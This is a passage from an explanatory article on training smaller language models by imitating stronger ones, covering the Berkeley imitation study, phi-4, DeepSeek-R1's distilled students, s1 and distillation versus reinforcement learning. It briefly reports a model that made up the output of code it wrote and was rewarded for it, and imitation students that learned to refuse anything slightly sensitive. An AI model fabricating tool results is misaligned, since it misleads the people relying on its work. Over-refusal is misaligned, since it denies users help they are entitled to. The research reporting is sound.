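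About 70 crowdworkers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, without knowing which was which. The team left out programming requests because crowdworkers couldn't judge them reliably. It also used four tests with known answers. Other researchers had given two of them, MMLU and HumanEval, to Vicuna. The other two were Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

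### High ratings and flat test scores

Crowdworkers judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The 70% includes ties, so the student didn't necessarily win most comparisons. A student as good as its teacher would reach 70% if 40% of the comparisons were ties and it won half of the rest. If 60% were ties, a student at 70% would have won only 10% of the comparisons and lost 30%. GPT-4, which judged answers to the same requests, favored ChatGPT slightly more than the crowdworkers did.

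The ratings soon stopped improving as the team added data. On the four tests with known answers, students trained on the broad dataset did no better than the base model, however much data the team used, and on some tests they did worse. This didn't surprise Gudibande and colleagues, because ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA had, and a little extra text could hardly make up the difference.

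A larger base model did help, with both the ratings and the test scores rising steadily from GPT-2 to LLaMA 13B. GPT-2 was also four years older than LLaMA, so size wasn't the only difference, but the team meant size as a stand-in for the base model's overall quality. It concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models than from copying ChatGPT. By the same reasoning, a company is easy to copy if its only advantage is private data for fine-tuning a freely available base model.

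The true gap between ChatGPT and the imitation models may have been smaller than it looked. OpenAI hadn't disclosed ChatGPT's pretraining data, and Gudibande and colleagues pointed out that the data might include some of the test questions, which would inflate ChatGPT's scores.

### Copying a single task

The team also tried imitating ChatGPT on one task at a time. For factual questions, it showed ChatGPT five examples in the style of Natural Questions, such as when the first Harry Potter film came out, and asked for more questions with answers of a few words. It repeated this to collect 6,000 examples. For summaries, it had ChatGPT summarize 200,000 passages from Reddit, then tested the students on news articles.

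On Natural Questions, LLaMA 13B scored 20% before imitation and ChatGPT scored 31%. The student scored 15% after training on the broad dataset and 27% after training on the 6,000 questions:

gap recovered (broad) = (15 − 20) / (31 − 20) = −45%

gap recovered (narrow) = (27 − 20) / (31 − 20) = 64%

The table also gives results for the smaller student and for the summaries. The summary score measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person.

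| Test | Student | Before | Broad data | Narrow data | ChatGPT | Gap recovered, broad | Gap recovered, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 | −50% | 36% |
| Natural Questions | 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 | −45% | 64% |
| News summaries | 7B | 22.18 | 28.69 | 29.21 | 39.89 | 37% | 40% |
| News summaries | 13B | 27.25 | 30.66 | 33.64 | 39.89 | 27% | 51% |

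Six thousand questions can't have taught LLaMA many of the facts in the test. Most of the gain probably came from learning to give what it already knew as a short answer. Natural Questions counts only exact matches, so "Frank Sinatra" is right and "The singer was Frank Sinatra" is wrong. A model trained on long, chatty answers can therefore lose points without losing any knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues also attributed the falling scores to a mismatch between conversational training data and the tests.

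Another possible reason for the narrow student's success is that some of its training questions may have resembled the test questions. The team took its example questions from the benchmark's validation set and removed duplicates from the generated data, but it describes no check for generated questions that were similar to those in the test set.

Whether the training data was broad or narrow mattered much less for summaries. The 7B student did nearly as well after training on general conversations as it did after training on 200,000 dedicated summaries. A summary needs little outside knowledge, because the facts are in the article. Broad imitation seems to work better when the student mainly has to learn what a good answer looks like.

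### What the students copied

To measure style, the team compared each student's answers with ChatGPT's. Because ChatGPT's own answers vary, the team also had it answer the same requests a second time. The last column below uses the similarity between ChatGPT's two sets of answers as the teacher's score and applies the same formula to the student with the most data.

| Measure | LLaMA | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer | Gap recovered |
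|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Overlap in words with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Correlation in length with ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

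The same kind of training widened the gap on factual questions by 45% but closed between 77% and 100% of the gap on these measures of style. Training on the first 20 million tokens was enough to close more than half of each style gap.

One of the paper's examples shows how this could mislead a rater. The question was how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. ChatGPT and the student both gave an opening paragraph, a numbered list and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the student's answer described REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action, when standard REINFORCE has no critic. A rater would need to know the subject to notice the error, and few crowdworkers do.

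The students also copied ChatGPT's caution, and produced less toxic text as the amount of imitation data grew. Imitation can also make a model too cautious. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), Wang, Ivison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington tested LLaMA 13B on prompts meant to draw out hateful language about particular groups. It produced toxic text 82.6% of the time before training on ShareGPT conversations and 2.5% afterwards, compared with 27.7% for ChatGPT. The researchers suspected that their students had learned to refuse anything even slightly sensitive, while ChatGPT balanced refusals against being helpful.

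### Training on unfamiliar facts

Gudibande and colleagues thought that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use what it learned in pretraining. If so, imitating a teacher that knows much more could do harm. Suppose a training example asks who was mayor of a small town in 1954, and ChatGPT gives the right name. A student model that saw the name in pretraining learns to retrieve it, but one that didn't can only learn to answer such questions with a confident name, and may then make one up when asked about another town. John Schulman of OpenAI and others had made this argument before, and the Berkeley team repeated it without testing it directly.

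Gekhman, Yona and colleagues did test this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using one of Google's PaLM 2 base models. They asked the model each question many times with different prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned the model on datasets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts.

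The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped training at the best point, usually after five to ten passes through the data, including the unknown facts did almost no harm, but after 50 passes it did a great deal. Of the test questions that the base model had reliably got right, a model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% correctly at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. A model trained on facts that the base model sometimes got right still answered 97.5% correctly after 50 passes.

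Across all the runs, a simple equation predicted accuracy fairly well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K is the share of the whole training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the same for unknown examples. If half the training set is known and half is unknown, a model would score about 40.6% after learning only the known half and 36.4% after learning both.

The effect Schulman described is therefore real. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a possible mechanism, in which learning a new fact makes the words of the answer more probable even in unrelated contexts. But the effect probably doesn't explain the Berkeley students' lower scores on Natural Questions, because the Berkeley team trained for a single pass, and in the PaLM 2 experiments the damage came much later. A mismatch in format is the more likely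 cause.

### Gains that the Berkeley team did not find

Other researchers got better results from similar data. The Vicuna team's MMLU scores had kept rising as they trained on more conversations. Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA on their own ShareGPT collection and found gains in several subjects. They also trained a 65-billion-parameter model, five times as large as Berkeley's largest.

| Test | LLaMA 13B | 13B student | ChatGPT | Gap recovered, 13B | Gap recovered, 65B |
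|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.3 | 49.3 | 67.9 | 27% | 28% |
| GSM8K | 14.5 | 27.0 | 76.0 | 20% | 35% |
| HumanEval, best of ten attempts | 28.6 | 34.1 | 88.4 | 9% | 22% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39.3 | 40.4 | 66.1 | 4% | −29% |
| TyDi QA, questions in 11 languages | 43.2 | 30.5 | 51.9 | −146% | LLaMA already ahead |

Some of the MMLU gain may come from learning the answer format, because Wang and colleagues gave the models no solved examples on that test. Format can't fully explain the gain in mathematics, because every model saw eight worked examples first and the 13B student still nearly doubled its score. Scores on TyDi QA probably fell because little of the training data was in languages other than English.

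These results contradict the Berkeley team's finding that broad imitation brings no gain in knowledge, programming or mathematics, but they support its conclusion about base models. LLaMA 65B without fine-tuning scored 58.7 on MMLU, 50.0 on GSM8K and 46.9 on HumanEval, well above the 13B student on all three.

The content of the answers also mattered more than their length. Wang and colleagues trained another LLaMA 13B on 100,000 examples that included reasoning steps written by people. The answers were about a seventh as long as those from ShareGPT, yet the model scored 40.0 on GSM8K, compared with 27.0 for the model trained on ShareGPT. They argued in reply to the Berkeley paper that imitation data could improve models significantly if it covered a wide enough range of skills.

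Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, looked at style and skill separately. The hypothesis in their title holds that a model gets nearly all its abilities from pretraining, and that fine-tuning only adds style and format. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and other models on growing numbers of examples. About 100 examples were enough to fix most errors of format, but errors of reasoning kept falling as they added more. Accuracy followed a power law,

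P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is accuracy, D is the number of examples and b depends on the model and the task. Each doubling of the data thus multiplied accuracy by the same factor, at least up to the few thousand examples they had. Their mathematics examples came from GSM8K's own training set instead of a teacher model, so this is evidence about fine-tuning in general.

They also repeated the comparison between ratings and scores. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of good chat answers and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The chat-trained model got 14.7% of the GSM8K test right, and the mathematics-trained model got 46.5%. But when OpenAI's GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it rated the chat-trained model's answer better 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-trained model's 0.24%.

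### Orca, phi-4 and much larger datasets

Microsoft responded to the Berkeley result with Orca (2023), a small model trained on millions of explanations from OpenAI's models instead of ordinary chat answers. Its developers reported larger gains than earlier imitation had produced. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), a paper on synthetic training data, credits Orca with showing that detailed explanations from GPT-4 substantially improve a small model's reasoning.

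Explanations help because they include steps that a bare answer leaves out. If three pens cost $2, a student learns little about how to price twelve pens from the answer "$8". From an explanation, the student learns that twelve pens make four sets of three, which cost 4 × $2, and can use the same steps with other numbers. But Orca also had far more data than the Berkeley models, and some of it came from a stronger teacher, so we can't tell from its gains alone whether the explanations, the amount of data or the stronger teacher mattered most.

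The Berkeley team had not ruled out a result like this. The first version of its paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), said that developers could close the gap only with a better base model or an "unwieldy amount of imitation data". The 2024 version says that merely adding more imitation data won't close it, but still suggests that an extremely large and diverse dataset, closer to the scale of pretraining, might be enough.

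Microsoft later built a dataset on that scale. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) describe a 14-billion-parameter model whose training data included about 400 billion tokens of synthetic text, some 2,700 times the size of the largest Berkeley dataset. They had language models turn web pages, books and code into exercises, discussions and worked problems. They ran the generated code to check it, and took majority votes among several answers to improve accuracy. They name GPT-4o as the teacher. The table compares phi-4 with GPT-4o and with a Chinese model of phi-4's size.

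| Test | phi-4 | Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 80.4 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 56.1 | 42.9 | 50.6 |
| MMLU | 84.8 | 79.9 | 88.1 |
| HumanEval | 82.6 | 72.1 | 90.6 |
| SimpleQA, hard factual questions | 3.0 | 5.4 | 39.4 |

Phi-4 surpassed its teacher in competition mathematics and graduate science. It also did well on American mathematics contests held after Microsoft had finished collecting the data, so it can't simply have memorized the answers. Gudibande and colleagues had written that the teacher's abilities roughly cap what an imitator can reach. But Phi-4's developers also used tens of millions of problems from people and checked many of the answers, so it is not a pure imitator and had ways to avoid its teacher's mistakes. Because they trained it from scratch, there is no earlier score to use in calculating the gap recovered.

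Phi-4 scores far below GPT-4o on SimpleQA. Its small size probably explains much of this, because Qwen 2.5 14B did almost as badly and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 20.9. A small model seems to learn problem-solving methods from a teacher much more easily than facts.

### Facts and reasoning in later students

More recent student models have shown the same weakness on facts. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared five models trained on reasoning traces with their base models. Averaged over SimpleQA and TriviaQA, all five scored lower than their base models, by 0.4 to 9.6 points. A 70-billion-parameter Llama fell from 21.9% to 16.9% on SimpleQA after training on traces from DeepSeek-R1, which itself scored 28.5%, so it recovered −76% of the gap between the base model and DeepSeek-R1. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*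 (2025) also found more false answers on three other tests.

The Berkeley results for mathematics and programming have not held up. *RLKD* (2025) cites a student model with 32 billion parameters that nearly matched OpenAI's o1-preview in both after training on 17,000 reasoning traces. Better base models contributed to results like this, but a lack of data clearly didn't hold the Berkeley students back, since they had about 87,000 examples.

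Fine-tuning sometimes does more than bring out what the base model can already do. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), a student distilled from DeepSeek improved even on problems that its base model had almost never solved in 256 attempts. Another student, which had learned a way of reasoning but no new knowledge, improved mainly on the easier problems and often did worse on the hardest.

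*Beyond Imitation* (2026) summarizes several findings that small models can struggle to learn from a much stronger model's traces, even when the traces are correct, so the strongest model available may not be the best teacher for a small one.

The form of an answer is still the easiest thing to teach a model. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model with a billion parameters needed very little fine-tuning to learn the layout of a reasoned answer, and that its reasoning improved afterwards through reinforcement learning.

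The Berkeley students picked up lists and a confident tone from ChatGPT, but the line between style and capability is less clear for reasoning traces. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a student of DeepSeek-R1 used logical connectives and humanlike turns of phrase about as often as its teacher, and suggested that this style of reasoning may itself be more effective. *ReJump* (2025) found that each attempt at a solution within the students' answers was less likely to succeed than in the base models', but the students made more attempts and more varied ones, so they reached the right answer more often. Copying the style of a reasoning trace can therefore give a student the habit of trying another approach.

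## Models trained on reasoning traces, 2025 to 2026

The chatbots of 2023 learned mostly from finished answers. In 2025 developers began to train students on reasoning traces instead. These students closed roughly 70% to 90% of the gap to their teachers on a hard mathematics contest. The chatbots of 2023 had closed about a third at best, on much easier school problems. The newer students also started from better base models, so the traces don't explain all of the improvement.

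### What a trace adds to an answer

The contest is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), for strong high-school students. In one problem from 2024, Alice and Bob take turns removing 1 or 4 counters from a stack. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Contestants must find how many starting stack sizes, up to 2,024 counters, allow Bob to force a win.

The answer is 809. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so the answer alone contains about 10 bits of information, and a student can memorize it without learning anything about games.

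Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, print a trace that their model wrote for the same problem. In condensed form, it goes like this:

1. Call a stack "winning" if the player about to move can force a win, and "losing" otherwise. Bob wins when Alice starts from a losing stack.
2. A player who faces an empty stack has already lost, so 0 is losing.
3. From 1, the player takes the last counter, so 1 is winning. From 2, the only move leaves the opponent 1, so 2 is losing. From 3, the player can leave the opponent 2, so 3 is winning.
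4. Continuing in this way gives the losing stacks 0, 2, 5, 7, 10, 12 and 15. The differences alternate between 2 and 3, so the losing stacks have the form 5m or 5m + 2.
5. Up to 2,024 there are 404 positive numbers of the form 5m and 405 of the form 5m + 2, which makes 809.

A textbook solution might contain only the last two steps. The trace also shows how to begin when no formula comes to mind, by trying small cases and looking for a pattern. It never proves that the pattern continues, though a careful solution would. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of that name, similarly argues that solutions written by people aren't always the best training data, because they often leave out reflection and checking.

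Training on traces also teaches a model to write more before it answers, which gives it more computation per problem. On a set of contest problems from 2024, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 711 and solved 24.7%. Extra computation doesn't help as much when a model uses it for separate short attempts. On AIME 2024, taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

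### DeepSeek's own students

DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, then used R1's outputs to train six smaller models. Four started from Qwen models by the Chinese company Alibaba, and two from Meta's Llama models.

The training set had 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total, 29 times as many as in the largest Berkeley dataset. Roughly three-quarters of the samples were reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics and programming. For these, DeepSeek generated several traces per problem and kept only those that reached the right answer. The other samples covered tasks such as writing and translation. DeepSeek fine-tuned the students on this text and used no reinforcement learning on them.

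For comparison, DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | R1's samples | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B | R1's samples | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B | R1's samples | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
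| Qwen 14B | R1's samples | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B | R1's samples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B | R1's samples | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B | Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | The teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Imitation beat reinforcement learning by 25.6 points on AIME and won every other comparison too. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the 32B model scores 26.7% on AIME and can stand in for the student before imitation:

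gap recovered (imitation) = (72.6 − 26.7) / (79.8 − 26.7) = 86%

gap recovered (reinforcement learning) = (47.0 − 26.7) / (79.8 − 26.7) = 38%

On GPQA Diamond, the same calculation gives 58% and 27%. The student's reasoning traces came from an earlier version of R1 that scored 74.0% on AIME, and the student closed even more of the gap to that model, 97%.

The student had a big advantage, because R1 has 671 billion parameters and had already found out, by trial and error, which ways of reasoning work. The other Qwen model had to find them itself. When DeepSeek had earlier tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, their answers grew longer and more repetitive but no better on AIME. (A later attempt with a Qwen model specialized in mathematics went better. It reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's instruction-tuned version.)

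DeepSeek trained both R1, the teacher, and the students, so it could read R1's traces in full and generate as many as it wanted. But the students learned only from text, so an outsider with the same traces could have trained them the same way. Whether R1 itself learned from OpenAI's outputs is disputed.

### s1 and its thousand problems

Muennighoff and colleagues, at Stanford and three other institutions, trained the instruction-tuned Qwen 32B on reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which at the time returned its traces to customers.

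"s1: Simple test-time scaling" started with reasoning traces for 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Removing faulty examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could already solve left 24,496. The final set of 1,000 was drawn from these across 50 subjects, favoring long traces, except that 384 examples from especially good sources skipped the later filters. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

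The student's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, which closed 70% of the gap to Gemini's 60.0%. The team then added budget forcing, in which software blocks the model's attempt to stop reasoning and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", and after "Wait" it counted again and found three. Budget forcing raised the student's score to 56.7%, closing 90% of the gap, but the extra 6.7 points came from more computation during the test, not from more imitation.

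The choice of problems mattered a lot.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 selected problems | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Choosing the 1,000 longest traces gave the best GPQA score, 59.6%, but a lower score on MATH-500. Training on the full set took 394 GPU-hours, compared with 7 for the selected problems, with no clear benefit. AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the full set's effect on the AIME score runs from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 20.

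Other developers trained models of the same size on traces from different teachers. If the Qwen score of 26.7% serves as the starting point for all of them, the results look like this:

| Student | Traces | Teacher | Teacher's AIME score | Student's AIME score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, without budget forcing | 1,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 60.0 | 50.0 | 70% |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 43.3 | 71% |
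| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 63.3 | 69% |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 32B | 800,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 86% |

The first three agree so closely partly by luck, since one more correct answer would move s1's figure by 10 points. But Bespoke-32B, which had a stronger teacher than Sky-T1 and the same number of traces, scored 20 points higher. Returns seem to diminish quickly in the last two rows. Training on 17,000 of R1's traces brought a gain of about 37 points, and training on 47 times as many brought only 9 more.

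The s1 team later replaced Gemini's traces with R1's, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recounts, and considered the resulting model better.

### New skill or existing ability

A model is unlikely to learn contest mathematics from 1,000 examples. Muennighoff and colleagues think that Qwen had already picked up the ability from the trillions of tokens in its pretraining, and that fine-tuning "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from their result.

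The errors in the training data support this view. By the team's grading, only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces reached the right answer. A model is unlikely to learn correct mathematics from wrong solutions, but it can still learn to work slowly, try small cases and check its work.

One way to test the idea is to give the untrained model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p each time, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

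pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If the trained student solves only problems that the untrained model also solves within a few hundred attempts, the training may just have made existing ability more reliable. Solving problems that the untrained model fails in that many attempts is better evidence of new skill.

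By this test, DeepSeek's students did learn something new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared the 7B Qwen student with its base model, and the student stayed clearly ahead no matter how many attempts each had. A version of the same base model trained by reinforcement learning stayed within the range of problems the base model could already solve.

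By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* found that a student that learned only a way of reasoning improved mainly on problems its base model could already sometimes solve. This result may not apply to s1, because the student in that paper trained only on problems its base model could solve, whereas the s1 team removed problems that Qwen could solve.

Another experiment in the same paper measured how much of a teacher's improvement a student can gain by training on the teacher's text. The researchers took a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters that solved 62.6% of a mathematics test, and used reinforcement learning to improve a copy to 74.8%. They then trained the original on up to eight correct answers per problem, taken either from its own attempts or from the improved copy's. Its own answers raised its score to 63.4%, while the copy's raised it to 74.2%, closing 95% of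 the original gap between the two models. Both sets of answers were correct, so the copy's better way of reaching them must have made the difference. Conditions were ideal, though, because teacher and student had the same size and pretraining.

I expect that a small training set like s1's mostly changes how a good base model uses what it already knows, and that a set like DeepSeek's also teaches the model methods it lacked.

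### Imitation and reinforcement learning on the same questions

Reinforcement learning did better than imitation when Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) gave both methods the same questions in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, although DeepSeek's result makes imitation look much better. For all but the smallest student, Javaheri's team used a 14B Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning as the teacher, which supplied one trace per question. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests.

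| Base model | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | |
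| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | |

(The team lacked the computing power to run the combined method on the larger models.)

Imitation worked better than reinforcement learning only with Qwen2.5-Math 7B. This model tended to write Python code and then make up the code's output. It often got the right answer anyway, so reinforcement learning strengthened this tendency. Training on the teacher's traces, which contained no such code, removed it.

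The two studies differ mainly in the teacher's size relative to its students and in how much text it supplied. R1 was far larger than its students, and DeepSeek trained them on hundreds of thousands of its long traces. The 14B Qwen teacher was closer in size to its students and gave them one shorter example for each question, while reinforcement learning let them make many attempts. Imitation is therefore most attractive to a developer who is far behind and can collect a lot of the leader's text.

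The base model also made an enormous difference. After imitating the same teacher, the 3B Qwen scored 71.6% and the 3B Llama 19.8%.

*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a 2026 paper from the same line of work for the machine-learning conference ICML, also considers what a model can solve over many attempts. Reinforcement learning improves a model's success rate on a single attempt more than imitation does, but imitation more efficiently widens the range of problems the model can solve given many attempts.

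The explanation lies in what each method penalizes. Imitation minimizes

Σ p(a) · ln(p(a) / q(a))

where p is the teacher's probability for an answer and q the student's. This is the soft loss given earlier, minus a constant. Javaheri and colleagues show that a common form of reinforcement learning instead minimizes

Σ q(a) · ln(q(a) / p(a))

where p now belongs to an ideal teacher that almost always answers correctly. In an invented example, methods A and B both lead to the right answer and C leads to a wrong one.

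| | A | B | C | Imitation's penalty | Reinforcement learning's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal teacher | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Student 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Student 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.88 |

Imitation favors Student 2 because Student 1 rarely uses a method that the teacher uses half the time, while reinforcement learning favors Student 1 because it is right 99% of the time, compared with 80% for Student 2. But on a harder problem that only method B can solve, a student with Student 2's habits would try B far more often than one with Student 1's.

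### What reinforcement learning adds after imitation

In all five runs where Javaheri and colleagues followed imitation with reinforcement learning, the combination gave the highest average score. Its advantage over reinforcement learning alone ranged from half a point for two of the Qwen models to 6.8 points for Gemma, with 6.2 for Llama 3B.

As noted earlier, imitation supplies the first successes that reinforcement learning needs. In DeepSeek's version, the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets the score

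A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the attempt's reward and the other two numbers come from all 16 rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive score more likely and attempts with a negative score less likely. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the problem teaches the model nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16. If imitation raises its success rate to 5%, the chance becomes 56%, and reinforcement learning can then make the success more reliable.

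DeepSeek expected that reinforcement learning after imitation could substantially improve its own students, but left this to other researchers. This second stage also makes imperfect data more useful to outsiders. By September 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were showing customers summaries of their models' reasoning instead of full traces. Javaheri and colleagues found that a small student trained only on summaries and final answers did worse after imitation than one trained on full traces, but about equally well after reinforcement learning. They tested models with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, so the result may not hold for much larger students or other subjects.

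Reinforcement learning may also extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model more than early experiments suggested. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which longer, carefully controlled training did this, and argues that ordering the problems by difficulty can also do it. If that holds for large models, a follower has less need for the leader's reasoning traces.

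### Teacher strength and student size

A stronger teacher is usually better, but only up to a point. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured this at Apple with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, training on up to 512 billion tokens. They started from the standard formula for a model's loss in ordinary pretraining,

L = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

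where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants that researchers fit to experiments. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. For a student, the team added the teacher's own loss as a third input. The teacher's size and training data turned out to matter only through that loss.

As the teacher improved, the student improved too, until it could no longer represent or learn what the teacher was doing and began to get worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The gap depends on how well each model can learn, which is only partly a matter of size. In some runs the student outperformed its teacher.

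The team also compared distillation with ordinary pretraining. Distillation was more efficient if a teacher already existed and the student's training budget stayed below a threshold that rises with the student's size. With enough data and computation, ordinary pretraining did at least as well. A follower who uses a leader's model meets the first condition without paying to train a teacher.

Apple's students learned from the teacher's full probabilities during pretraining, so the formula can't predict the effect of fine-tuning on traces. Bespoke-32B's lead over Sky-T1 suggests that R1 was not too strong a teacher for a 32B student, though much smaller students can learn poorly from a strong teacher's traces.

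### Whether students learn when to think hard

A student model could learn to write long traces without learning when a problem needs one. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, January 2026) tested this on 14 models, including R1 and all six of DeepSeek's students. The first idiom in the title is about a man who copies the way people walk in another city and forgets how to walk.

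The team gave the models reasoning tasks such as arithmetic and logic puzzles, for which earlier researchers had timed volunteers. It then calculated the correlation between the length of a model's reasoning and the time people needed. For R1 the correlation was 0.64, so R1 tended to write more where people took longer. The correlation was 0.34 for the students and 0.53 for comparable Qwen and Llama models that had not learned from R1. The students also used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as those models.

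Hu and colleagues blame the training method. Imitation gives a filler phrase as much weight as the decisive step of a proof, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a long trace only if it leads to a right answer. They conclude that the student models copied the form of the teacher's reasoning but not its ability to adjust the amount of reasoning to the problem.

The evidence for wasted effort is good, but the students also learned to solve more problems, so this conclusion goes too far if it means that their reasoning is only for show. Their average accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 85.7% for the comparison models and 97.2% for R1, so they closed 37% of the gap. Many of the tasks were too easy to distinguish the models further, since several models got everything right. The comparison models were also not always the students' starting points. For instance, DeepSeek built its 7B Qwen student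 on a base model, but the comparison model was the instruction-tuned version.

### How another model's text can do harm

Imitation can also make a student worse at reasoning, even when the teacher is stronger. In 2026 researchers fine-tuned several models on other models' answers to the everyday requests in the Alpaca dataset. They gave each student 200 problems from each of four tests. The students mostly kept their scores on MMLU and on a test of following instructions, but some did much worse on MATH-500 and on olympiad problems. Qwen models scored lower even when the answers came from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

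The researchers favor the explanation that the student adopts a style of reasoning it hasn't practiced. For example, Qwen models normally lay out mathematics with headings and formulas, but they stopped doing so after training on answers from a small Llama model.

Several experiments support this explanation over permanent damage:

- A little further training on the student's own earlier answers, about unrelated topics, usually restored most of the lost performance.
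- When the researchers supplied the opening of a solution in the student's old style, the student recovered quickly.
- Training on lists of numbers from the other model, which contain no reasoning style, did much less harm.
- When the researchers attached the other model's answers to one label and the student's own answers to another, the student did worse only under the first label.

Reinforcement learning helped in some cases but not consistently.

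DeepSeek's student models fared differently because their training data contained hundreds of thousands of worked problems in the new style. Training only on a stronger system's ordinary chat answers is riskier. Along with the mismatch in answer format, this may have contributed to the falling scores in the Berkeley experiments.

### Why outsiders can't use the teacher's probabilities

In on-policy distillation, as described earlier, the teacher scores text that the student wrote. In a common version, which *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) describes, each token that the student writes earns the reward

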